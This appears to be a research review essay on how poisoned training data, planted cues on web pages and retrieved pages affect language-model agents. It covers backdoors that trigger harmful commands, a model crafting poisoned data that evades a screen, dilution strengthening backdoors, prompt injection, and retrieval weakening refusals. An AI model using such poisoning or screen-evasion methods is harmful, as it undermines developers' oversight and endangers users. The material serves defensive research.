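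The rest of the difference probably comes from the behaviour and the post-training. Any garbled output counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to produce one particular command, in a format it learns only later, after three rounds of clean training. Souly and colleagues tested their main models straight after pretraining, and they write that they don't know whether such backdoors would survive realistic safety training or whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Their figure of 250 documents is a good estimate for a simple behaviour in a model fresh from pretraining, but the agent results suggest it is far too low for a harmful action in a finished product.

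It is also unclear whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. The same 50,000 documents worked much better in a corpus of 40 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, which would suggest that the share matters. But the two models differed in size, and results varied so much between identical runs that one comparison is weak evidence. If the share does matter, an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger corpus. In this study, 0.1% of the corpus was roughly 500,000 short documents, which a determined group might manage to place. In a corpus the size of Beam's, 23.8 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 119 million documents of the same length.

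### A planted cue on a live page

To use a rare cue, an attacker has to get poisoned documents into the training corpus and later put the cue where an agent will read it, such as on a web page. An agent comparing hotels might open a guest review that is normal except for an odd string of characters. The review doesn't need to contain instructions, because the model learned how to respond to the string months earlier, in training.

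Someone who checks only one of the two routes could miss this attack. A monitor that scans web pages for instructions to AI systems would find none in the review. A developer who searched the training data might find the poisoned documents, but would have to pick them out of billions of others, probably without knowing the cue. Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of the attack by adding a short passage containing the cue, such as an excerpt from a message, to an unrelated command-line task. The 10.5% figure comes from these tests, which did not include agents browsing real sites.

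If a plain instruction on the page worked, as it does in an ordinary indirect prompt injection, few attackers would go to the extra trouble of the combined attack. It would make more sense against agents that have learned to ignore instructions in web text.

The victim supplies the natural cue as part of a legitimate request, so the attack doesn't need a web page to deliver it, and a developer can't simply delete it from the model's input. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking both what an agent has read and what it is about to do, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands.

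### Which planted text gets through the filters

Both sets of experiments mixed the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it past the web crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites is to get through. They worked on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training data for language models, and posted nothing on live sites.

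The estimate multiplies three fractions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of the pages in the sample, 3.4% had comments. When software extracted the main text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Filters for form, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those pages. An attempt to plant a comment on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think is feasible with automated posting. The true number may be higher, because many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show.

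One filter kept 5.5% of pages with planted text and 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, so most pages failed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Graf and colleagues found no significant sign that the filters treated planted text differently from normal comments. These filters judge whole documents, so a few bad sentences are more likely to pass when they appear under a well-written article.

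An attacker could not plant text through advertisements, because sites load them separately from the page and their text never appeared in what the crawlers extracted.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, so rewriting would probably have stopped most of the poison in the gibberish experiments. A rare cue survived in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Cleaner prose doesn't require removing a fluent, ordinary sentence, even if someone planted it.

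Planted claims of this kind changed what models preferred, at least at first. A model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons without poison, and in 71.5% when 0.1% of its training tokens were poisoned. After clean post-training, the figures were 51.3% and 54.0%. Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the agent backdoors grew stronger with size. This may be because a general preference affects the model's everyday answers, which post-training changes, while a backdoor stays inactive until its cue appears. The two studies also used different post-training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

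In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a widely used corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning of the problem.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

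A developer could use a capable language model to screen its training data for anything suspicious. In Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues' *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), a Claude model was asked to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. With enough attempts, it succeeded. However, Claude could test its attempts against the screen, which an outsider usually couldn't do, and Anthropic has other defences.

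A poisoned dataset that has little effect by itself can become more harmful when mixed with clean data. This contradicts the assumption behind screening that harm is a property of the documents. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at a task, all with the same special instruction. When they later gave the model that instruction, 7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before the training. They then trained a model on a mixture of 20% poisoned examples and 80% clean ones without the instruction. Misaligned answers under the instruction rose to 16%.

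According to Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples all share both a task and a cue, so they don't show which of the two goes with the bad behaviour, and the model tends to connect it with the task. Adding clean examples of a similar task without the cue leads the model to connect the behaviour with the cue instead, which creates a backdoor. A developer that tested the poisoned set by itself would have seen almost nothing wrong, and might have added clean data as a precaution. So far the researchers have shown the effect only in small models with purpose-built datasets, and nobody knows whether it occurs in pretraining, where the clean text is far more varied.

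### Commercial filters and the largest models

Nobody outside the large developers can say how much planted text would survive their filters. The 0.13% estimate comes from the pipeline behind one open dataset, Dolma 3, and Graf and colleagues warn that commercial crawlers and filters may behave differently. Dolma 3's filters are public, so an attacker can test planted text against them. Keeping filters private makes such testing harder, but it also stops outside researchers from checking whether those filters are any better. Testing may not help attackers much, though. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on what had passed, survival did not improve significantly.

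The pretraining experiments were also much smaller in scale. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens, while Beam's corpus is about 90 times larger. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, since attack success rose with every increase in size they tried, but they tested only up to 4 billion parameters. Many developers also finish pretraining with a phase of carefully chosen, high-quality text, which none of the agent experiments included. That phase might weaken a backdoor, as extra clean training did with the language-switching one, or leave it intact, as post-training did in the agents.

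## Theory: why control over training data does not extend to the context

Even if a developer's filter removed every dangerous document and every planted one before training, the model would still read whatever pages an agent fetched for it. Theoretical work on what such a filter could guarantee follows two lines. The first concerns knowledge, since a fetched page can supply what the filter removed. The second concerns instructions, which a page can add even if the model's knowledge is exactly what the developer intended.

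### Tigers, zebras and a fact put back

The argument about knowledge comes from *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. The strictest form, exact unlearning, must produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A model trained on perfectly filtered data already meets that standard, so filtering can't prevent anything that exact unlearning can't prevent.

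The paper uses a toy world with six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants to stop people from using the model to reason about tigers removes the concept completely. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because reasoning about other animals requires them. A user can then restore the concept in one sentence by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model would do badly on zebras.

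Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and express it roughly as follows:

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

M is the original model, X is the material the developer wants removed, and M′ is the model after X is removed. Given a prompt that describes what is missing, M′ responds to X about as M did without the prompt. The paper states this informally and doesn't define how similar the two responses must be. It offers no proof or experiment, so it describes something that can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

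On this account, even perfect removal of forbidden knowledge fails because that knowledge is a combination of parts that are useful elsewhere. For example, the chemistry behind explosives also appears in school essay questions. A developer also cannot easily list the parts in advance, because it is hard to foresee which harmless facts will lead a model to a harmful conclusion.

How much the context can undo data filtering depends on whether it supplies the missing facts or only prompts the model to use what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* tested the second case in two ways. One test put 16 solved exam questions before the real one, and the other used a computer search to find a string of characters that would push a model towards right answers. Filtering held up fairly well in both because, unlike the abstracts in the open-book test, neither text contained the biology that the models lacked.

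A model also needs enough background to make sense of a description, though it may not need much. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from scattered phrases, and that users could elicit it with a suitable prompt. But a model that mistakes bone cysts for bacteria may not learn much from a hospital report. The tiger is an easy case because it can be defined in one sentence. Practical laboratory skill takes more than a sentence to convey, and the paper gives no reason to think that a page or two would restore it.

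### Filters on what the model reads

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge must also keep suppressing attempts to reintroduce it while the model is in use. They consider teaching the model that some subjects are off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

They also expect filters on the context to have limits, based on *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which has two of the same authors. *LLM Censorship* treats a filter as a rule that passes texts in a permitted set unchanged and replaces all others, for example with a refusal. The limits arise when the rule depends on what the text means.

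Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls within a permitted range. Since models read and write programs, no filter can judge all such text by what it would do. The researchers concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but cite virus detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

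Their main proof covers text of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some of a model's outputs and forbids others. A code book can then pair permitted texts with forbidden ones. If the user might have the code book and the model can apply it, any permitted text might stand for its forbidden partner, and a filter based on meaning would have to block it. The filter has no access to the code, so the same reasoning applies to every text it permits, and the only consistent filters are those that block everything or nothing.

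This proof assumes a model that can apply any code without mistakes. Real models can't, although a tool for running programs brings them closer. By the proof's definition, a filter also fails if it can ever be wrong, but a filter that stops nearly all harmful text is still worth having.

Glukhov and colleagues add a more practical problem that affects every kind of filter. A user can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations, each harmless on its own, and then combine them. An agent could do something similar without intending to evade the filter, by reading 20 pages that the filter would rightly pass and drawing a conclusion that none of them states.

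Most of what an agent reads is not disguised, however. A published virology paper is in plain English, and a classifier like those developers run on training data could recognise it when the agent opens it. The proofs matter most when the user is trying to get round the filter, because the user can choose the code used to disguise the text.

A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), uses standard cryptographic assumptions to prove that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This shows that such models exist, but not that any model now on sale is one of them. The proof covers external filters without access to the model's weights, and the paper concludes that a safe system can't rely on a model for intelligence and a separate filter for judgement.

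### Commands and information in one stream

A page can also contain instructions that a model may follow. Choosing the training data more carefully won't stop this, because developers train assistants to follow written instructions, and removing bad documents can't stop a model from following unwanted instructions without also weakening its ability to follow wanted ones.

In December 2025 David C of the National Cyber Security Centre compared the problem with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL, a computer language, to send commands to a database. If a website pastes text from a form straight into a command, a visitor who enters SQL may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up,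 even if it contains SQL.

A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from the developer's rules, the user's request or a fetched page.

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy if someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its own on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards safer defaults. He therefore advises limiting the damage, mainly through ordinary software that restricts what the model can do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

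### How well models keep the two apart

The absence of an enforced boundary doesn't mean that a model always confuses the two. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model separates them. They treat a model g as taking two inputs, a task s and some data d, and add a short extra command x, the probe, to one or the other:

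separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of the difference between the model's answers in the two cases. A model that joins its inputs together answers the same way wherever the probe is, so it scores 0. A model gets a high score if it obeys the probe when it appears in the instructions but only processes it when it appears in the data.

Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers wrote probes whose answer is a single word that would hardly appear otherwise. For example, a model might have to judge the mood of a business report that also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the request. The practical score is the share of probes that a model does not obey when they are in the data, counting only those it obeys when they are given as instructions. The test set has 9,160 items.

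The table gives averages for seven open-weight models. The right-hand column shows how often a model obeyed the probe when it was supposed to, as a rough check that the model still worked properly.

| Method | Separation score | Probes obeyed as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% |
| Best hand-written explanation in the prompt | 53% | 62% |
| Extra prompt text found by computer search | 45% | 70% |
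| Fine-tuning | 96% | 50% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem, but the models then failed to follow many commands they should have followed. GPT-4, which is not in the averages, rose from 21% to 95% when given a written explanation, without becoming less useful. However, it still followed hundreds of probes in the data, and Zverev and colleagues warn that it had helped to write the test. Larger models were no better at separation than smaller ones, perhaps because they could more easily do both tasks at once.

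These models are old, and their low scores without any help are partly an artefact of where the researchers placed the data. They put it in the part of the prompt normally reserved for the user, whose requests a model is trained to answer. The probes were also harmless, single-turn questions. The study is better evidence that separating instructions from data was a learned habit, which varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, than of how often a current agent would fail to do it.

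Some of the same researchers then tried to build the distinction into the network. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the model. Tokens from the instructions keep their usual numbers. For tokens from outside sources, the software rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" in an email therefore enters the network with different numbers from "send" in the user's request, and whoever wrote the email can't alter this marking through the text.

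Compared with the same models trained to rely on markers in the text, ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 points, with little change in usefulness. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injected instructions, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The software enforces the label, but the model still has to learn what to do about it, whereas a database handling a parameterised query does not have to learn anything.

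A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would treat every web page purely as information. It would ignore any commands in a page but would still learn from the page what a tiger is.

### The dispute over what filtering is worth

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering training data was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that clever prompts and stolen weights are not a concern if the model knows nothing useful. But removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do, and Wei expected the problem to get worse as models use tools to do their own research. A much broader filter might work better, but it would make the models far less useful for science.

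Anthropic prefers classifiers that check requests and answers while the model is in use, partly because it can update them when someone bypasses them. Rathi and Radford point out that people have bypassed such classifiers with few resources too. Wei limited the conclusion to this kind of misuse and thought the balance might differ for material with few legitimate uses.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, replied that the field needed more evidence than this before giving up on filtering. Wei had not said how careful the filters were, whether the tests were exams or realistic tasks, or whether Anthropic had run the experiments at full scale or extrapolated from simpler ones. It also mattered whether the company had replaced the removed documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing them with harmless biology documents had prevented most of the damage to the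 model's general biology knowledge. The objection is fair, since Anthropic's only detailed public result, from Chen and colleagues, was more favourable to filtering.

The co-author also argued that Anthropic can watch how people use its models and refuse them service, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safety training and run it unobserved. Removing a safeguard does not, however, give the model knowledge that was never in its weights.

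A commercial test of data curation came in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, but kept general programming. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, which was higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures.

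That reduction is small, given that filtering worked better as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments and this model is over a thousand times larger than any they tested. The result fits Wei's account better. But attacking software draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept, so this may be an extreme case of the zebra problem. Medicine or virology may separate more cleanly from related subjects, and one company's figure for one subject isn't enough to show whether the trend in small models continues in larger ones.

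### Does control over retrieval make filtering redundant?

In the discussion of Wei's post, one participant extended the reasoning to a filter that removes all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else. An agent can still find that knowledge on the web, so the developer needs some way to stop the agent from using it, such as training it not to or monitoring it. The developer can apply the same method to an unfiltered model, and so no longer needs the filter.

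The value of filtering training data depends on what else the developer controls. Blocking dangerous pages still leaves the model able to answer from facts in its weights, so it makes filtering more useful. Only a check on the model's answers and actions, whatever their origin, could replace both filtering and page blocking.

Such a check would also have to be close to perfect. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests. With an unfiltered model, each miss may produce an answer straight from the weights. With a filtered model, the agent also has to open the right page, and if a separate check on pages misses 20% of those, the share that gets through is:

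0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two checks fail independently. A disguise that gets past one may well get past the other, so the true benefit would probably be smaller. This is still the usual argument for layered defence, and *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as one layer for the same reason. The redundancy argument doesn't address Wei's objection that whether the layer is worthwhile depends on how much useful science the filter removes.

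*Deep Ignorance* (2025) noted that people can search for themselves, which is another reason to think retrieval hardly matters. Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that this view reflected a time when models were mostly chatbots. He can program well, but he gets much more done with agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who could find and read every relevant paper might still gain a lot from an agent that reads them and carries out the work. That makes controls on use more important. It also means filtering can achieve less, unless a model without the background knowledge turns out to be a worse researcher.

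Filtering is hardest to call redundant when only trusted users are meant to have access to the removed material. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful output as a security problem and managing it with access control and user monitoring. *Deep Ignorance* suggested one example, a restricted library for trusted customers, but restricting the library protects nothing if the same facts are already in the model's weights. The *Deep Ignorance* co-author who answered Wei proposed a variant in which the developer trains one filtered model for nearly everybody, then continues training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. The copy should have deeper knowledge of the subject than a model that looks things up, but anyone who stole its weights would get that knowledge too.

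Restricting access to a library works only for material that isn't freely available. If the papers are on the open web, the company also has to keep its other customers' agents from reading them there, so it again has to filter context, with the same limits as before.

With an open-weight model, the user chooses the search tool and can delete any monitor, so nobody else can enforce restrictions. O'Brien now fears that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for such models, and that his own study was too optimistic. He argues that a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it in context, and that nobody yet knows how to build one. It would also have to preserve the model's ability to understand permitted descriptions, because the model uses the same general skill to read forbidden ones.

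## Retrieval experiments: the same model with and without web pages

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* showed that a passage can supply facts missing from a model's weights. When a model already has the facts, refusal training keeps it from sharing them, but web access might also weaken that training. Several teams have tested for this effect using ordinary pages that were not written to hijack an agent.

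### Refusals with Wikipedia and web search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares how five models respond to the same requests with no retrieval, with a Wikipedia search tool and with a web search tool. Four were open-weight models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two sets of requests tested for social bias and two for harm. The harm tests were XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks someone might give a web agent, such as spreading misinformation.

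Retrieval made the agents more accurate on factual questions but less likely to refuse. The table gives refusal rates for some of the combinations with one of the study's two web agents.

| Model | Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | XSTest | 96% | 68% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | XSTest | 98% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma 3-4B | SafeArena | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
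| Mistral-7B | SafeArena | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SafeArena | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

Averaged over all five models and four tests, the refusal rate was 87% without retrieval, 66% with Wikipedia and about 64% with the web. Nearly all of the decline came with Wikipedia, which is edited by volunteers and contains little dangerous material, though Yu and colleagues describe the decline as continuing as access broadens.

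Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm. The study also rated the safety of answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. With web access, Qwen's score on XSTest fell from 4.91 to 4.14. Llama's refusal rate on the same test fell by ten percentage points, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88, so most of its extra answers were presumably harmless.

The bias results are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues removed the invented scenarios from one set of questions so that a search engine could handle them. This left short comparisons between two groups of people, and some of these have a factual answer. In one of the study's examples of bias, the agent's answer from Wikipedia agrees with the statistics, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent that looks up and reports such an answer may be working as intended.

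The researchers also tested copies of the open-weight models with the refusal mechanism removed, and they write that ordinary models with retrieval often behave less safely than these. This is sometimes true on the bias tests, but not for Qwen on XSTest, where the modified model refused 6% of requests and the normal model with web access refused 55%.

### How much a safety prompt restores

Yu and colleagues tested a safety prompt that told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. They conclude that such prompts fail, though by their own figures this one restored a little under half of the lost refusals on average. On SafeArena, it raised the refusal rate of Llama with the other web agent from 61% to 82%, the same rate as without retrieval. But it had no effect on Mistral in the table above, and GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia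 refused less often on XSTest with the prompt (76%) than without it (85%). A developer could reasonably add such a prompt but shouldn't rely on it.

The amount of retrieved text made little difference. A single document accounted for most of the drop in one Llama model's refusals, and ten documents in each of four rounds of searching lowered them only slightly more. A better search method, which found 50% of the relevant documents instead of 17%, didn't lower refusals further.

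Yu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat the request as a summarising task, so that it no longer judges whether to answer. Or the agent's standing instructions to search and respond may compete with its safety training. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because every agent received new instructions and new text together.

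### Pages that argue against the request

A later study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), varied these factors one at a time. It took 320 harmful requests from a standard test set and collected 1,405 unaltered web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 graded each page for relevance to the request and for stance. The stance scale ran from 1, for a page that warns or argues against the act, to 5, for a page that directly provides what was requested. Most requests had one page at each level of stance.

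The researchers chose the page for each trial, so the agent's search skill did not affect the results. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| How the page reached the model | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the request | 2.47 |
| Fetched by the model, which then answered in the same turn | 2.66 |
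| Fetched in an earlier turn, before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched the page and answered in one turn. Most of this increase also occurred when the researchers pasted the page in, so the page's text contributed more to the increase than the tool did.

Joining the two steps still added about 0.2 points. Nawal and colleagues think that a model that has already acted on a request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse it afterwards. A harmless greeting before the request gave only about a third of the benefit of separating the steps, so an extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference. Separating the steps also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 69% to 85%, but it may be hard to do in practice because the user's request usually determines which page the agent needs.

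Even pages that warned against the act raised the harm score, to an average of 2.25:

(2.25 − 1.80) / 1.80 = 0.25

The study's headline increase of 25% is a relative change in the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. It doesn't mean that a further quarter of the requests succeeded. The scale starts at 1, so measured from the bottom of the scale, the rise is from 0.80 to 1.25, or 56%. With pages that provided what the request asked for, the average score was 2.91.

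The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Scores rose in seven of the eight models, but only five of the rises were statistically reliable. For all four Qwen models, the reported rise is larger than the upper end of the study's 95% confidence interval. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model has a reported rise of 0.93 and an interval of 0.33 to 0.77. The intervals may cover a slightly different set of requests, and they suggest that the true average is below 25%.

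When the researchers replaced the pages with ones on unrelated subjects, the average score was 1.72, slightly lower than with no page. The agents still had their tools and their instructions to fetch and answer. Contrary to one of Yu and colleagues' explanations, those instructions therefore can't be enough to weaken refusals, and the page has to be about the subject of the request.

### Where the harmful details came from

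In one trial, a model refused to write a piece of propaganda when it had no web page to read. When given a fact-checking article that debunked the propaganda's claim, the same model wrote the piece and added citations that don't appear in the article.

Nawal and colleagues looked for the origin of harmful material in answers from two Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. A warning page made the answer more harmful in 26 cases for one model and 28 for the other. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the pages at about 2 and that of the answers above 4. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

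The researchers also got each model to answer without its usual refusals and without a page, to see what it already knew. They could compare only 25 cases, but in most of them the wording of the agent's answer was closer to this unaided answer than to the page.

A further test measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with a refusal. For the smaller model, the probability fell from 83% with no page to 18% with a warning page. When the researchers replaced the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the probability rose back to 65%. Reading about the subject seems to make the model more likely to answer, and the model then probably writes the harmful part from what it learned in training.

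If so, filtering might be more useful for an agent with web access than the open-book test suggests. A page of safety advice may loosen a model's refusals, but a model that never learned the dangerous details would have little to add to the page. This inference is untested. No model in the study came in both filtered and unfiltered versions, and the detailed tests covered only two models from one family.

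The study's evidence for this inference is mixed. With a warning page in the context, the larger Qwen model averaged 4.15 on requests it could have answered harmfully unaided and 2.25 on the rest, which fits the inference. But warning pages raised the smaller model's score on 35% of the requests it could not answer unaided and 16% of those it could. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to the requests it could answer having high scores already, which left less room for a rise.

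Many of the requests also don't require specialised knowledge. Any fluent model can write propaganda or a threatening message, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the model. The inference applies at most to subjects such as virology, and only when the web page doesn't supply the specialised details.

### Filters on pages, requests and answers

Filtering incoming pages is a poor defence against this effect, since there is no good reason to block a warning. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 19% of the pages that opposed the act and only 39% of those that directly provided what was requested. Replacing each page with a short summary, which keeps the page's subject, helped somewhat. In six models, 22% of answers scored 3 or more without a page, 47% with the full page and 39% with the summary.

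Showing the classifier the request and the page together worked much better, flagging 86% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. But most of the signal came from the request. When the researchers kept the pages but replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, the classifier flagged 35%.

Checking the finished answer reduced the share of harmful answers to 5.1% with a page and 3.6% without one. However, the false-positive rate for agents with a page was 21% to 25%, which would annoy many users.

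### Larger and commercial models

Most of these models are small, and the effect appears to shrink in larger ones. Yu and colleagues compared four Gemma models with and without Wikipedia. On XSTest, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 31 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 in the 27-billion one. On SafeArena, it lowered the rate by 58 points in the smaller model and 21 in the larger. Yu and colleagues rightly stress that the gap persists at every size, but the trend is at least as important for anyone worried about current models.

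Nawal and colleagues repeated their test on six commercial models, leaving out requests for copyrighted text because the pages didn't match them well. A warning page raised the harm score by less than 0.1 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. The average increase for the small open-weight models was 0.45. Separating the fetch from the request made DeepSeek-V3's answers more harmful.

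In these trials the model could not choose whether to open the page. With an optional web tool, a model can refuse a request before searching, so it never reads a page that might have led it to comply. When the researchers gave 11 models the harmful requests and an optional web tool, o4-mini used the tool for 1.4% of them and the smallest Qwen model used it for 85%.

Yu and colleagues also tested Operator, an OpenAI agent with a browser and other tools. It refused 79% of XSTest requests, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator plans and acts in addition to reading web pages, so web text may not cause the whole difference.

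Both studies relied on AI graders, which agreed fairly well with people on the samples people checked. A bigger limitation is that the requests state their harmful purpose openly, which makes them easy to refuse. Someone trying to misuse an agent would probably make an innocent-sounding request, and these tests don't measure how retrieval affects responses to those.

### Bad examples and a model's general conduct

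Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that putting such examples in the model's context can have the same effect without training. If web pages could do this too, an agent might start to misbehave because of the pages it read, and documents about well-behaved AI in its training data might not prevent it.

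Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the way bad examples reach the model matters. They put eight answers giving reckless advice on finance or extreme sports into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same wording appeared either as an assistant's earlier replies, for the model to continue, or as documents for it to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, and a Claude model judged its responses.

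Fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned with the documents. With the earlier replies, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model with the earlier replies told the user to cut off their social support, while the model with the documents recommended learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

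The layout of the text made no difference, but misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68% when Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue in the style of the financial documents. The same instruction had no effect with sensible documents of the same length. The increase therefore required both a bad example and an instruction to imitate it. An ordinary web page provides at most the example, and a page that also included such an instruction would be an indirect prompt injection.

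A retrieval test came closer to normal use. The researchers built a collection in which half the documents gave harmful advice, and a search component picked eight for each question to show the model as evidence. On questions about the documents' subject, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of sports answers were unsafe. When the researchers asked the model to continue in the documents' style, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. Even then, answers to unrelated questions changed little. In the finance test, 4.5% of them were misaligned, which was not a significant increase.

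The effect also depended heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Grok 4.1 imitated bad financial advice in 35% of answers when the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but in under 2% when it came from a tool. In Gemini, a standing instruction to treat the material as untrusted evidence eliminated the misaligned answers, though the researchers did not try attacks optimised to bypass the instruction.

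These results are more reassuring than those on refusals, and they come from newer models. Reading a relevant page can make some models more willing to grant a harmful request, but reading bad advice doesn't seem to change how they treat other people. The study can't show how much of that stability comes from the training data and how much from post-training.

### Test answers kept out of training and found online

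Developers also curate training data to keep test scores meaningful. A model that has seen a test's answers during training will score well even without the ability the test is meant to measure, so publishers of test sets often include a marker string that lets developers find and remove the questions. An agent with a search tool may still come across the answers while taking the test. The rate of this search-time contamination directly measures how often text that developers tried to keep out of training reaches the model through the web.

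Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three Perplexity search agents on three tests. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the agents found such a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a science test. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, saw a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

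Questions with a leaked answer might also be easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because few questions were affected, the drop would change an agent's overall score by about half a point at most, which matters only when the leading models are nearly tied.

The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to the originals, but many of the copies came from users who had access and reposted the questions, sometimes with the marker string removed. A developer who filtered its training data by that string would also miss the copies that lack it.

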